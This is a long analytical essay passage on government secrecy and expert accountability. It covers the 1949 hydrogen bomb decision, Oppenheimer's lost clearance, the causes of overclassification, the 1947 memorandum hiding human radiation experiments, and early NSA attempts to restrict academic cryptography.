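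Stiglitz imagines a town with only one doctor. When a treatment fails, the doctor can blame patients for not following instructions. He can also refuse to share information, saying it would weaken their confidence in his cures, and he may be partly right because of the placebo effect. If the town had several doctors, a bad one's patients would eventually switch to another. Citizens who distrust the nuclear weapons agency have no second agency to go to, so they must rely more on public argument to check it, and secrecy makes that argument harder.

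### Rivals on the inside

Incumbents can check one another. Bethe and Kidder disagreed sharply about Morland's article, and each corrected the other on matters that no outsider could have raised. Weber describes rulers who surrounded themselves with boards of experts so that the experts would keep each other in check. This can work well if the rivals have different interests and can all see the same evidence.

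Even people with access to secrets often cannot check the experts' claims. Galison reports that need-to-know rules keep classification officials in different fields from comparing methods, so each group develops its own habits. Legal access may not be enough either. *To the Grave* (Roebke, 2021) recounts that in 1951 the defense secretary withheld the size of the nuclear stockpile from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Rivals may also share an interest in keeping a program going. The *Harvard Law Review* warned in 1972 that the only experts on a secret weapon may be people with a stake in it, which leaves Congress little choice but to accept their assessment.

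Rivalry among insiders also does little for outsiders who never hear about it. Weber thought a constitutional king could control his officials better than an absolute monarch, because the king could hear the public's criticism of them, while the absolute monarch depended on what his officials told him. An insider's dissent is therefore most useful when it reaches someone who can act on it and who doesn't owe their position to the people the dissenter is criticizing.

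### Judging by results

Perhaps outsiders can judge experts by their results instead of their methods. Voters do this with the economy, and Weber thought that laypeople could judge an official's expertise only after the official had served. This works when results are frequent and visible and people can tell what caused them.

Preventing a rare catastrophe has none of these features. Suppose an outsider believes there is a 70 percent chance that a danger is real. If it is real, it has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, even with good secrecy. Ten years without a disaster should lower her belief only to about 68 percent. Incumbents will naturally credit their secrecy, and critics will say that there was never anything to fear, but the record is only weak evidence about which side is right.

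Stiglitz points out that officials who disclose little get credit for good results they did not cause and blame for bad results they could not have prevented. When a policy fails, they can also say that things would have been worse without it. Sometimes the results themselves are sensitive. To decide whether to continue the war in Vietnam, Americans in the late 1960s needed to know how it was going, but the same information might have helped the enemy.

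Results are a better guide to the harm secrecy does. Outsiders can count accidents, cancelled projects and wasted money once incumbents disclose them, without learning how to build anything dangerous. Galison mentions the A-12, a Navy attack aircraft that never worked, which the United States spent $2.7 billion developing under special secrecy. The public could judge that program by its results, but only after the government had spent the money.

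## How clearances decided who could judge nuclear policy

The government decided to build the hydrogen bomb twenty-four years before the public could read the main advice against it. In September 1949 an American plane over the North Pacific picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test. Several physicists, officials and members of Congress then called for a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that insiders called the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, nine people chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, about the proposal. The committee's legal role was to advise on "scientific and technical matters" (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952, *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee*).

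### The report of October 30, 1949

Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee met in Washington, and none supported an all-out program to build the Super, a proposed hydrogen bomb. The committee's report (1949) gave the Super a better than even chance of success within five years. It warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked, and that the bomb's power had no limit except the difficulty of delivering it.

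The members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the Super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, wrote that the United States should never build one, because it "might become a weapon of genocide." They thought American atomic bombs would be an adequate reply if the Soviet Union used one. The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" but made their renunciation depend on other countries. They wanted the United States to invite every nation to pledge not to develop it. They thought American instruments would very probably detect the tests that a cheating country would need, even without inspectors.

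The committee also asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement of policy. The statement would describe the destruction a Super could cause and name its main fuel, but leave out how to ignite it. This would have kept the technique secret while opening the decision to debate. All five members of the Atomic Energy Commission favored public discussion, although they split three to two against the bomb, according to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989).

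Much of the argument required no secret knowledge. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, asked President Truman why scorching a thousand square miles with one Super was worse than doing it with 143 atomic bombs, a question any voter could consider. The cost was harder for outsiders to judge. Lee DuBridge, a physicist on the advisory committee, calculated that a bomb with 1,000 times the energy would devastate about 100 times the area, because the area grows with the two-thirds power of the energy. For any realistic target, he thought, thirty atomic bombs would do as well as one Super. He estimated that each Super would use up material and reactor time that could otherwise produce eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he concluded that the Super was only two to three times cheaper for the same destruction. An outsider could follow the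 arithmetic, but the figure of eight depended on secret design details.

### A public debate without the advisers

When the press learned of the Super in November, Truman barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing it in public. A debate began anyway, without the advisers who had written the report. The chemist Harold Urey and the physicist Arthur Compton, who were not government advisers, publicly supported the bomb. Two other supporters, the Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, had already lobbied McMahon privately in October. Alvarez, who was not invited to the advisory committee's meeting, stood at the entrance to the building and watched who went in.

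Some opponents also preferred to keep quiet. Bethe feared that a public quarrel would push the Soviet Union into a race, and the physicist Leo Szilard thought Americans were not yet ready to make an informed choice.

Truman approved the program on January 31, 1950, in a seven-minute meeting. He announced the decision but not his accompanying order that officials release nothing more without his approval. Conant and others on the losing side believed that secrecy had defeated them. Galison and Bernstein instead call the decision "virtually inevitable," given Truman's inclinations, his worries about public and congressional opinion, and his trust in Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who favored going ahead. In a poll that week, which supports their view, 73 percent of respondents backed the bomb and 18 percent opposed it.

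The same poll found the public almost evenly divided on whether to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first. By March, 68 percent wanted to try for international control before proceeding and 23 percent did not, although more than three-fifths expected the attempt to fail. The public did not know that Fermi and Rabi had proposed something very similar and explained how to detect cheating, or that on March 10 Truman had secretly ordered preparations for producing the bomb. Secrecy kept them from hearing the best-informed case for trying an agreement first, though it probably did not decide whether the United States built a hydrogen bomb.

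Fear of espionage had helped bring about the March order. The day after his announcement, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, was a Soviet spy. Some newspapers reported that Fuchs had given away the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer told officials privately that the Soviets would be "marvelous indeed" if they had made progress with what Fuchs knew, because there had been almost nothing useful to steal. Bethe later dismissed as nonsense the popular story that Fuchs had given the Soviets useful hydrogen bomb secrets, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). The key document on the question is a top secret technical history that Bethe wrote in 1952, and the government has declassified only part of it.

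### What readers learned in 1974

Critics had long suggested that Oppenheimer's committee exaggerated the technical difficulties of the hydrogen bomb because its members disliked the weapon on moral grounds. Herbert York answered them in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* in 1975, a year after the government released almost all of the committee's report. He pointed out that the committee had estimated a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, which was not a pessimistic estimate when nobody yet knew how to build it.

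York also asked what would have happened if the United States had followed the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had gone ahead anyway. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets would have tested their first true hydrogen bomb in 1955, as they did. A large Soviet test in August 1953 would already have prompted an American crash program, which York thought would have succeeded between September 1955 and April 1956. A gap of a few months would have mattered little, because turning a prototype into an arsenal takes years and the United States had a large stock of atomic bombs. York thought it more likely that the Soviets would have needed until 1957 or 1958 without the American test of 1952 to spur them on and perhaps give them clues in its fallout.

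This is a persuasive defense of the committee's judgment, but York knew how the Soviet program had turned out and Truman did not. In October 1949 John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, wrote that American ignorance of Soviet work was "so nearly complete" that nobody should assume any timetable. Lawrence and Alvarez feared that the Soviets were already ahead. Neither side in the secret debate had good information about the Soviet program, which would have helped Truman more than a public debate.

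### Bethe's article in *Scientific American*

In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission told its scientists, including consultants, not to discuss even unclassified technical aspects of the hydrogen bomb. According to Physics Today's *H‐Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950), the Commission soon withdrew that wording, which might have implied that it approved of what others said, but apparently kept the order.

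That month the Commission also stopped the presses at *Scientific American*. Bethe had shown colleagues a draft of his article on the hydrogen bomb, and the Commission had seen it. The historian Alfred McCoy, writing in the magazine in 2020, recounts that the publisher, Gerard Piel, asked which passages the Commission objected to. It replied that any details could compromise national security, but eventually settled for cuts to four technical passages. On March 20 a Commission agent oversaw the burning of the copies already printed, although McCoy writes that one of the magazine's executives suggested burning them.

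The deleted material was probably not secret in any ordinary sense. Piel said others had already published some of it. The New Zealand newspaper The Press (1950) reported in *Hydrogen Bomb* that the editors had not considered any of it secret. These are the magazine's own claims, but the Commission refused to name specific objections, so outsiders had nothing to test them against.

There was still a respectable reason for caution, the same one behind the Commission's "no comment" policy. Bethe had briefed the advisory committee in October, so if he repeated even a published idea, a Soviet physicist might take it as confirmed. A magazine could therefore print an amateur's guess more easily than Bethe's explanation of why the guess was wrong.

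The cuts left intact Bethe's argument that Truman should reconsider, or at least promise that the United States would never use the weapon first. Piel also took the story to *The New York Times*, which put it on the front page. He did so partly to protect himself, because he feared that someone at the Commission would leak the affair to Senator Joseph McCarthy or other anticommunist investigators. The censorship probably drew more attention to Bethe's views than it took away. It may have had a more lasting effect on other cleared scientists, who now knew that the Commission could stop a magazine's presses without explaining what was wrong.

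### Oppenheimer loses his clearance

In 1954 the Commission revoked the clearance of Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the first atomic bomb. He no longer chaired the advisory committee by then, but officials still consulted him. Without a clearance, he could no longer read secret reports about later bombs, and the decision barred him from all government work, according to York's article.

The Commission cited "fundamental defects" in Oppenheimer's character and his many ties to Communists. Wellerstein (2022), in *Oppenheimer*, calls this stated motive a sham. He finds no real concern that Oppenheimer was a spy, and writes that Lewis Strauss broke the Commission's rules, and probably the law, to punish him. Strauss had been one of the hydrogen bomb's strongest supporters in 1949. Secrecy also made the hearing unfair. The Commission had already suspended Oppenheimer's clearance, so he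 had to argue for its return without seeing the classified evidence against him.

Teller testified that Oppenheimer was loyal, but said he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in "hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more." The two men had taken opposite sides in the 1949 debate over the hydrogen bomb. A clearance hearing is supposed to decide whether someone can keep secrets, but Teller came close to judging Oppenheimer on whether he gave the right advice.

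Even so, a fair hearing might have ended the same way. Wellerstein thinks it is hard to argue that Oppenheimer met the security standards of 1954. He had admitted lying to security officers, and while running Los Alamos he had an affair with a former girlfriend who had Communist ties. Henry Smyth, the only commissioner to dissent, thought Oppenheimer was flawed but not a security risk, and wrote that the security system was a means to an end and "nothing to worship."

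In December 2022 the Department of Energy vacated the decision against Oppenheimer because the Commission had broken its own procedures. The department did not say that he had deserved a clearance. By then he had been dead for more than fifty years, so the government could no longer use his advice.

Politics might well have ended Oppenheimer's influence even without secrecy. His clearance was about to expire, and officials could have stopped consulting him. Conant suffered a comparable defeat without a clearance hearing in 1950, when he lost an election for president of the National Academy of Sciences. Wendell Latimer, a Berkeley chemist who supported the hydrogen bomb, told the FBI that he had helped to defeat Conant because Oppenheimer "had Conant in his hip pocket."

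Revoking Oppenheimer's clearance did more damage than simply dropping him as an adviser would have, because it was an official judgment that he could not be trusted. It also frightened other people. Wellerstein mentions a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who tried to organize a protest in 1954. His professors told him to keep his head down if he wanted to avoid political trouble.

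Oppenheimer could still have argued in public, but he largely withdrew. In a comment on Wellerstein's essay, Howard Morland imagines him debating Teller, who could not have answered him with "if you only knew what I know." Oppenheimer would still have had to protect Restricted Data, so he could have said that Teller was wrong but not shown why. The audience would at least have learned that someone who had seen the secrets disagreed with Teller.

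### How the profession renews itself

Clearances also affect who becomes an expert. Universities teach nuclear physics, but a physicist who wants to learn modern weapon design needs secret reports, test data and computer codes. She gets them only after a laboratory hires her and the government clears her. Some of her best work may appear in classified reports or journals, which only cleared colleagues can read and criticize. After ten years she may be an outstanding designer with few publications that a university could use to judge her. If the government withdraws her clearance, she loses her job and most of the value of her training, and courts will probably not review the merits of the decision. So she has good reason to be careful about what she says, even if her managers never threaten her.

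Postwar vetting reached well beyond weapon designers. Roebke writes that the FBI checked the character and loyalty of everyone at the national laboratories, including people who did no secret research, and of students with federal grants. It investigated more than 140,000 people in less than two years. Many left-wing physicists lost their jobs and clearances, and the head of personnel at Oak Ridge lost his post for "homosexual activity." *The G-Men and the H-Bomb* cites FBI files that document how the bureau intimidated atomic scientists in the McCarthy years. Fear of communism drove much of this, and universities and film studios without nuclear secrets also dismissed suspected Communists. But in weapons physics, people who failed the vetting also lost access to the subject.

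Scientists' own choices also narrowed the pool of qualified experts. Between 1947 and 1949 only three senior physicists worked on the Super, for about eleven months combined. After Truman's decision, Los Alamos urgently needed more theorists. Bethe told its director, Norris Bradbury, that developing the weapon was "morally wrong." Richard Feynman also seemed certain to refuse. Scientists learned enough to judge the bomb by working on it, which excluded those who refused on principle. If this continues long enough, most qualified experts will be people who were comfortable with the program when they joined, even if nobody ever rejects a critic.

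Recruitment also depended on the approval of senior insiders. Bradbury thought that Julian Schwinger, a leading theorist at Harvard, might come if Conant, the university's president, indicated that it was appropriate. Bradbury did not think secrecy was helping him, and he wanted the Commission to tell scientists in general how the hydrogen bomb work really stood, since this would probably tell Stalin very little he did not already know or suspect.

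Former insiders remain subject to these rules for life. Kenneth Ford was one of the last surviving members of the American hydrogen bomb project when the Energy Department objected to his memoir, more than sixty years after the work it described (National Security Archive, *Hydrogen Bomb Physicist's Book Runs Afoul of Energy Department*, 2015).

### Critics with clearances

Even so, cleared experts disagreed with one another. The strongest criticism of the hydrogen bomb in 1949 came from the government's own advisers. In 1952, after lobbying by Teller, the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore to compete with the first. Scientists at each laboratory could examine the other's designs with knowledge that no outsider had. The competition was a better check on how to build weapons than on whether to build them, since Livermore existed largely because Teller wanted more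 weapons research. Yet York, Livermore's first director, became one of the best-known defenders of the advisers' 1949 advice, which Teller had opposed.

Congress was also an independent check, but it pushed almost entirely for more weapons. McMahon called the advisory committee's report "suicidal," and his Joint Committee often wanted larger weapons programs than Truman did. Its members could read nuclear secrets, but they depended on the executive branch to provide them. In 1951, after the Pentagon refused to tell them the size of the stockpile, they considered hiring ten guards for their vault before asking again, but balked at the $50,000 cost.

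The government also tolerated some open dissent. DeVolpi and colleagues criticized the Energy Department in print while working at a laboratory it funded, and they reported no pressure to stop. Officials helped two of them get the clearances they needed to assist *The Progressive*'s defense.

Bethe is the best example of an insider who criticized nuclear policy publicly and kept his career. In February 1950 he and eleven other physicists urged the United States to pledge that it would never use the hydrogen bomb first. After the Korean War broke out, he began consulting on the bomb, still hoping that it would prove impossible. The FBI searched his luggage in 1951, but he kept his access to the bomb's secrets. In the 1980s, a few years after his affidavit supported the government against Morland's article, he publicly attacked President Reagan's missile defense plan as unworkable and destabilizing.

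Bethe could do this partly because he was already famous when the system took shape. Unlike a designer who had spent her whole career at Livermore, he had a university post and a scientific reputation that did not depend on a clearance. His example shows that clearances did not dictate what insiders thought. But the public still had to get second opinions on nuclear policy mainly from people the government had once trusted to advise it.

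Being heard did not guarantee influence, either. In February 1950 Bethe, Oppenheimer and Albert Einstein criticized the course Truman had chosen, or the secrecy around it, on Eleanor Roosevelt's television program. Truman watched, and according to Lilienthal, he said that the country needed the ideas of such men but had to balance them with other kinds of people.

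## Overclassification and its causes

Overclassification is secrecy that no likely harm from release would justify, and estimates of its extent differ widely. In 1992 the Information Security Oversight Office reviewed nearly 11,000 classified documents and found that only 1.5 percent should not have been classified, with doubts about another 1.7 percent. Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of the National Security Council, thought that only 10 percent of classification was for the "legitimate protection of secrets," which would make most of it unjustified. Both figures come from *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter in the 1997 report of the Moynihan Commission, which Congress created and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired.

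### Counts and impressions

The commission collected most of the estimates below. William Florence's estimate comes from a 1976 CIA study quoted in the National Security Archive's *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (2013), and Jason Chaffetz's comes from Hathaway's *Secrecy's End* (2021).

| Date | Who | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Defense Science Board task force | Classified technical information could shrink by "perhaps as much as 90 percent" | Members' opinion |
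| Early 1970s | William Florence, retired Air Force classification official | 99 percent of at least 20 million Defense Department documents did not merit classification | One expert's impression |
| 1985 | Staff of two House subcommittees | About nine-tenths would not qualify under rules the staff proposed | Preliminary staff estimate |
| 1992 | Information Security Oversight Office | 1.5 percent wrongly classified, 1.7 percent questionable | Count from a document review |
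| 1996 | Steven Garfinkel, the office's director | 5 to 10 percent "at most" | Director's impression |
| 2016 | Jason Chaffetz, chairman of a House oversight committee | 50 to 90 percent "not properly labeled" | Range of other people's estimates |

The lowest figure in the table is the only one that comes from a count, but the office and its critics were probably measuring different things. The presidential order in force in 1992 required officials to classify information that fell into certain categories and could cause damage. According to the commission, they often classified everything in those categories. A reviewer who checks documents against a broad rule will find few violations, even if the rule covers far too much. The House staff were asking what would remain secret under a narrower rule.

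The 90 percent figure from the task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon on research, also covered more than wrongly classified documents. It included reductions from ending secrecy sooner, so a report that deserved two years of protection and got twelve would count. The nine members did not sample documents. They lacked time and staff, looked at classification in detail in only a few cases, and said they could recommend only a general philosophy. They wanted most research to be open and secrecy to concentrate on detailed drawings, manufacturing techniques, military plans and unrepaired weaknesses. Their figure is still worth taking seriously because the members, who included Edward Teller, knew the work and were not hostile to weapons.

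As solicitor general, the official who represents the government in the Supreme Court, Erwin Griswold argued in 1971 against publication of the Pentagon Papers, as The Hill's *The morality of government secrecy versus transparency* mentions. In a 1989 *Washington Post* article, he wrote that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication. He added that there was massive overclassification and that the classifiers' main concern was to avoid embarrassing the government. Columbia Journalism Review's *Unnecessary Secrets* agrees that the government never proved any harm. Damage from a disclosure can be hard to see, so this doesn't establish that every page was safe, but Griswold's statement is still useful evidence because he had warned the court of the danger himself. His wider remark about classifiers is an impression from long experience.

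The Moynihan Commission declined to give its own percentage for overclassification and thought that trying to calculate a precise one might be futile. It concluded from interviews, agency questionnaires and visits that officials classified more than national security required. One intelligence agency had classified a memo about a "family day" for employees' relatives because the person who signed it was under cover, though leaving out the name would have solved the problem. When commission staff asked why certain briefing slides were secret, officials gave answers such as "This is just the way we prepare our materials."

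Government inquiries have usually agreed with the commission's general finding. Goitein (2023), a legal scholar who testified to the Senate on the subject, traces the complaint to a 1956 Defense Department committee, which warned that overclassification had "reached serious proportions." The Pentagon's inspector general was an exception, calling the department's classification process "fundamentally sound" in 1995 and denying that needless secrecy explained the size of its holdings.

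Counts of how much officials classify do not help decide who is right. The 3.5 million "actions" that agencies reported for 1995 were rough extrapolations from samples, and a single action could cover one page or several hundred. For fiscal 2015, the Information Security Oversight Office reported 53,425 original decisions, which make something secret for the first time, according to infoDOCKET's *Access to Information* (2016). That was 14 percent more than the year before, but the rise could reflect more real secrets, more needless ones or better reporting. In *ISOO Security Classification Update FY18*, the office's director told the president that reforming its data collection would take several years. A better way to measure overclassification would be to give cleared reviewers from outside the classifying agencies a random sample of secret documents and ask what harm releasing each one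 would do.

### What a mistake costs the classifier

An honest official can overclassify a great deal if releasing a harmful document would hurt her much more than classifying a harmless one. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the first mistake carries a penalty of 100, in blame and damage to her career, and the second a penalty of 1, in paperwork. If the chance of harm is *p*, her average penalty is 100*p* for releasing the document and 1 − *p* for classifying it. These are equal when *p* is 1/101, so she classifies whenever she thinks the chance of harm is above about 1 percent. If the penalty for needless secrecy were 20, the threshold would be 20/120, or about 17 percent.

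Suppose she reviews 1,000 documents, each with a 2 percent chance of doing harm if released. At the lower threshold she classifies them all, though about 980 are harmless. At the higher one she releases them all, and about 20 do harm. Which policy is better depends on how much each kind of mistake hurts everyone else. If a harmful release does the country 100 units of harm and a needless secret does 20, classifying everything does 19,600 units of harm and releasing everything does 2,000. If a harmful release does 10,000 units, as the design of a terrible weapon might, releasing everything does 200,000, and she was right to classify.

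A high proportion of harmless secrets does not by itself prove overclassification. Even if nine-tenths of the secret papers on bomb design turned out to be harmless, classifying them all might be reasonable to protect the rest. The same proportion would not justify classifying papers on travel arrangements. Incentives go wrong when officials apply the same habits to both kinds of paper, because needlessly classifying either one has about the same small consequence for the official.

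The commission found conditions much like those in the example. About 94 percent of classification was "derivative," meaning that someone copied a marking from an earlier document or applied a guide. An estimated three million government and industry employees could do this. Most had little or no formal training, did not have to identify themselves on the document, and were not evaluated on whether they had classified properly. But someone who released a real secret could lose a clearance or face prosecution. Since 1995, officials who made original classification decisions had been required to give their names and a reason, but citing a category from the presidential order was enough of a reason.

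Classifiers sometimes gain from secrecy. The CIA study found that some offices published reports at the highest classification level because it gave them greater status. One office routinely added specially restricted material to its report so that a small press on the seventh floor would print it the same day, a day or so sooner than the ordinary printing shop.

Officials who overclassify information bear almost none of the consequences themselves. According to the Moynihan Commission, government and industry together spent over $5.6 billion on protecting classified information in 1995. The commission did not try to estimate the cost of delayed research or public distrust. Needless secrecy can also weaken the security it is supposed to protect. As Lin (2015) notes in *A Proposal to Reduce Government Overclassification of Information Related to National Security*, the 9/11 Commission found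 that overclassification kept agencies from sharing information with one another.

### The 1947 memorandum on human experiments

Nuclear officials also used classification to avoid lawsuits. During the Manhattan Project, doctors had injected plutonium into hospital patients to study how the body absorbed and excreted it. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, formerly the project's deputy medical director, recommended declassifying a report on two of these patients because he thought it revealed nothing beyond what the declassification guide already allowed. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the following month and overruled him.

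In February 1947, a declassification officer explained why a report on experiments on people should stay secret. The report did not mention the subjects' consent, and its cold tone would make a poor impression on the public. The officer warned that unless the legal paperwork was in order, the doctors and the government were open to "a devastating lawsuit." The presidential Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found the document at Oak Ridge almost fifty years later and describes the episode in *The AEC's Reaction*.

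On April 17, 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood extended this reasoning to all such records in a memorandum to H. A. Fidler, who worked on declassification. The Deseret News' *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994) printed the key sentences. Haywood wanted officials to withhold any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits" and to classify it as secret.

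That July the declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory asked the Commission to reconsider, and reported that the heads of the laboratory's biology and health divisions saw no threat to the national interest in declassification. The Commission refused because the injections had not been meant to treat the patients. It had recently required that experiments offer some hope of benefit and that patients agree to them, and it would declassify earlier experiments only if they had met the same conditions. It thus used rules meant to protect future patients as a reason to hide what doctors had done to earlier ones. Scientists used a fuller 1950 report about the injections to set safety procedures for plutonium, but the public could not get that report until 1971.

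The Commission had real secrets to protect in some medical papers, which mentioned nuclear measurements or cited classified technical work. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments also raises the possibility, in a footnote, that officials believed public anger would endanger the weapons program and therefore the country. But neither explanation fits the plutonium report well. Friedell had found no technical secret in it, and the risk of lawsuits is different from a threat by a foreign power. Treating the avoidance of public anger as national security would also let officials classify almost any misconduct.

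The case shows how a real danger can provide cover for classifying information for such reasons, but the memorandum doesn't show that officials usually did so. The committee accepted that some secrecy was merited, and found that the government had rarely classified the existence of human radiation research since about 1950. The Commission had declassification officers, locked files and secret stamps because of the bomb, and could use them against a lawsuit without outside permission. Its insurance and public relations staff reviewed medical papers before release until at least 1949, while its leaders said publicly that secrecy should extend only to national security. Someone who asked for a medical report and didn't get it could not tell whether it was withheld for national security or for some other reason.

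### Harmless pieces and harmful wholes

Defenders of broad classification reply that a foreign intelligence service reads together the documents that critics judge one at a time. A delivery schedule, a staff list and a budget line may each be harmless but together might reveal where a secret factory is and what it makes. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. Warren accepted a version of it in the Progressive case, and Obama's order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts.

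The argument is sound in principle. It also implies that hiding many harmless facts can protect a secret much better than hiding one, which critics tend to miss. Suppose a rival needs all ten of a set of harmless facts to reconstruct a secret, and has an 80 percent chance of discovering any fact that officials hide. If officials hide one, the rival completes the set 80 percent of the time. If they hide all ten, and the chances are independent, the rival succeeds only about 11 percent of the time.

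But the rival's chances of learning each fact are rarely independent. A spy who photographs one file may get all ten facts at once, and then hiding ten is little better than hiding one. The argument also fails when the rival can learn the same thing another way, such as from a satellite photograph or its own research. And since nearly any fact could be part of some larger picture, the theory could justify withholding nearly any fact. An official who can't say what the larger picture is, or roughly how a fact would help complete it, has not given a reason for withholding that fact.

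The family-day memo fails this test because its author could have removed the sensitive name and released the rest. The logistics of weapons systems are a harder case. The commission doubted that disclosing some of this information could do any damage, but a rival might use deliveries of spare parts to estimate how many aircraft could fly. The Energy Department has a better case for withholding the list of public sources that the Livermore physicists used to design a bomb, because the list would tell a newcomer which of many thousands of papers to read.

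Officials have tried to apply the theory beyond their own files. In 1986 the government proposed a new category of sensitive unclassified information because adversaries could search several databases and piece together technical secrets. The proposal raised the prospect of government control over commercial databases, and officials quickly dropped it after a public outcry. People could object because the government had announced the policy, but they have much less chance to do so when an official applies the same reasoning to a single document, since the explanation of how the pieces fit together may be secret.

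### Habit, self-protection and control

Habit probably explains most needless classification. Nearly all classification is derivative, so one cautious entry in a classification guide can produce thousands of secret documents without anyone reconsidering the danger. The slides that officials could not explain are a typical example, and the Navy's secret report on shark attacks in New York Harbor in 1916 may be another. Time's *The U.S. Mania for Classification* mentions that report among other oddities.

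Self-protection is harder to measure, because people seldom write down that they are hiding something to avoid blame. The 1947 memorandum is a rare exception. The incentive example describes a milder form, in which an official sincerely fears a leak and knows that nobody will punish her for excessive caution. She might not know which of the two motivated her.

Deliberate control means using secrecy to gain power over other people or to keep them out of a decision. The commission warned that officials had mixed this with legitimate protection. It gave the example of agencies that cited the need to protect intelligence sources when the information revealed no source, though they may have done so out of habit or caution. The Manhattan Project is a clearer case because its leaders worried that Congress might stop funding the bomb if its members knew about it. Such episodes are serious, but they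 do not show that most classification comes from a wish for control.

Classifying out of habit can entrench incumbents even when they don't intend it, if no outsider has the power to correct the habit. In 1997 hardly any outsider had that power. The oversight office could report improper classification, but the agencies decided whether to act, and it had formally reported an abuse to an agency only once. It made no on-site reviews of classified documents between 1994 and late 1996. Garfinkel, its director, described the work as "overseeing agency oversight." The office had no authority over Restricted Data and a related category of military nuclear information, which together made up 80 to 90 percent of the Energy Department's classification activity.

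The agencies also wrote much of the policy. Representatives of 35 of them sat on the Security Policy Board, which worked by consensus, so the least willing agency could weaken a proposal. The board usually met in secure rooms in case someone mentioned a secret. This excluded anyone without a clearance, even from discussions of how much the government should classify. A five-member advisory board was supposed to represent the public interest, but only three of its seats were filled, all by people with backgrounds in government security or intelligence. All seven seats on a separate council were vacant.

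These arrangements are better evidence of entrenchment than any of the percentages. Officials could keep overclassifying out of habit, and the people it harmed had no effective way to make them stop. Each official also had a reason not to be the first to change, which was to protect himself or herself. No one had to plan this, and most of the officials involved may have thought that too much was classified. Donald Rumsfeld, who ran the Pentagon twice, said in 2005 that he had long believed this.

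Insiders made some real reductions. The number of people who could make original classification decisions fell from almost 60,000 in the early 1970s to fewer than 5,400 in 1995. Intelligence agencies cut their special compartments from an estimated 800 in the late 1980s to roughly 300, and moved most of one kind of satellite imagery to a lower classification level so that more soldiers could use it. These changes mainly helped people who already had clearances, and did little to restrain the millions who could classify derivatively. The commission mainly proposed a law to set the basic rules for classification and require officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure. Tom Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, told Congress in 2016 that most of what the commission recommended had never happened.

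## Cryptography, from the 1970s to the secret findings of 2026

Cryptography is the study of how to make and break codes that keep messages private. In 1970 nearly all the Americans who understood it well worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which reads foreign messages and protects the government's own. It was about as hard for anyone outside the agency to judge its claims as it was for a physicist without a security clearance to judge a warhead. By 2003 the agency was letting officials protect top secret documents with a cipher that two Belgian cryptographers had designed openly, and nothing comparable has happened in nuclear weapons design.

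The change began in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which explained how two people who had never met could agree on a secret key over a line that anyone might be tapping. Three mathematicians at Britain's signals intelligence agency had independently worked out the same ideas between 1970 and 1974, but the agency kept their work secret until 1997. By then, the version developed outside the agency was protecting commerce on the internet.

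### Secrecy orders and export rules

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that discussing cryptography at a conference it was planning might break export law, which treated the subject as a munition. Meyer did not mention that he worked for the NSA, and the agency said he had acted on his own. On legal advice, two of Hellman's students did not present their papers that October. Hellman, whom Stanford was more willing to defend, presented them instead.

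Justice Department lawyers advised the White House in May 1978 that the government could not constitutionally use the export rules to stop private scientists from publishing their own ideas about cryptography. Their opinion did not bind any court, but it left the government without a legal equivalent of the born-secret rule.

Patent law gave officials a narrower power. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office must order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defense agency finds that disclosing it would harm national security, even if the government had no part in the work. An inventor who disobeys can go to prison for up to two years. Unlike the rule for Restricted Data, the Act requires an official to read the application and decide, so the inventor at least learns that the work is secret.

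In April 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one such order for an encryption device. Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle received another that month for a cheap voice scrambler they had invented for telephones and radios. Davida's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly, and the government lifted Davida's order within about two months. It lifted Nicolai's in October. The inventors could not dispute the danger because nobody had told them what it was, but they could embarrass the government by publicizing the orders.

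### Inman and voluntary review

Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, unusually argued the agency's case in public. In a January 1979 speech, he warned that unrestrained discussion of cryptography could seriously damage both of the agency's missions, because foreign governments might adopt ciphers the NSA could not read and might learn how to attack American ones. According to James Bamford's history of the agency, *The Puzzle Palace* (1982), Inman wanted the kind of authority over cryptography that the Energy Department had over atomic energy.

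He settled for much less. At his request, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a group of academics and an NSA lawyer to look for a compromise. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary scheme in which researchers could send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five people with clearances. The NSA's director would choose two, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from a list provided by the head of the National Academy of Sciences. Authors could still publish if the committee advised against it. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even this much restraint was unnecessary and would harm research.

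The physicist with a dangerous notebook would have done far better under this scheme than under the Atomic Energy Act. The agency would not have picked most of the people hearing her appeal, and she could have ignored them without committing a crime. But she might still not have learned why the agency objected. The scheme also needed researchers to cooperate, even though it asked them to delay their work on the agency's word.

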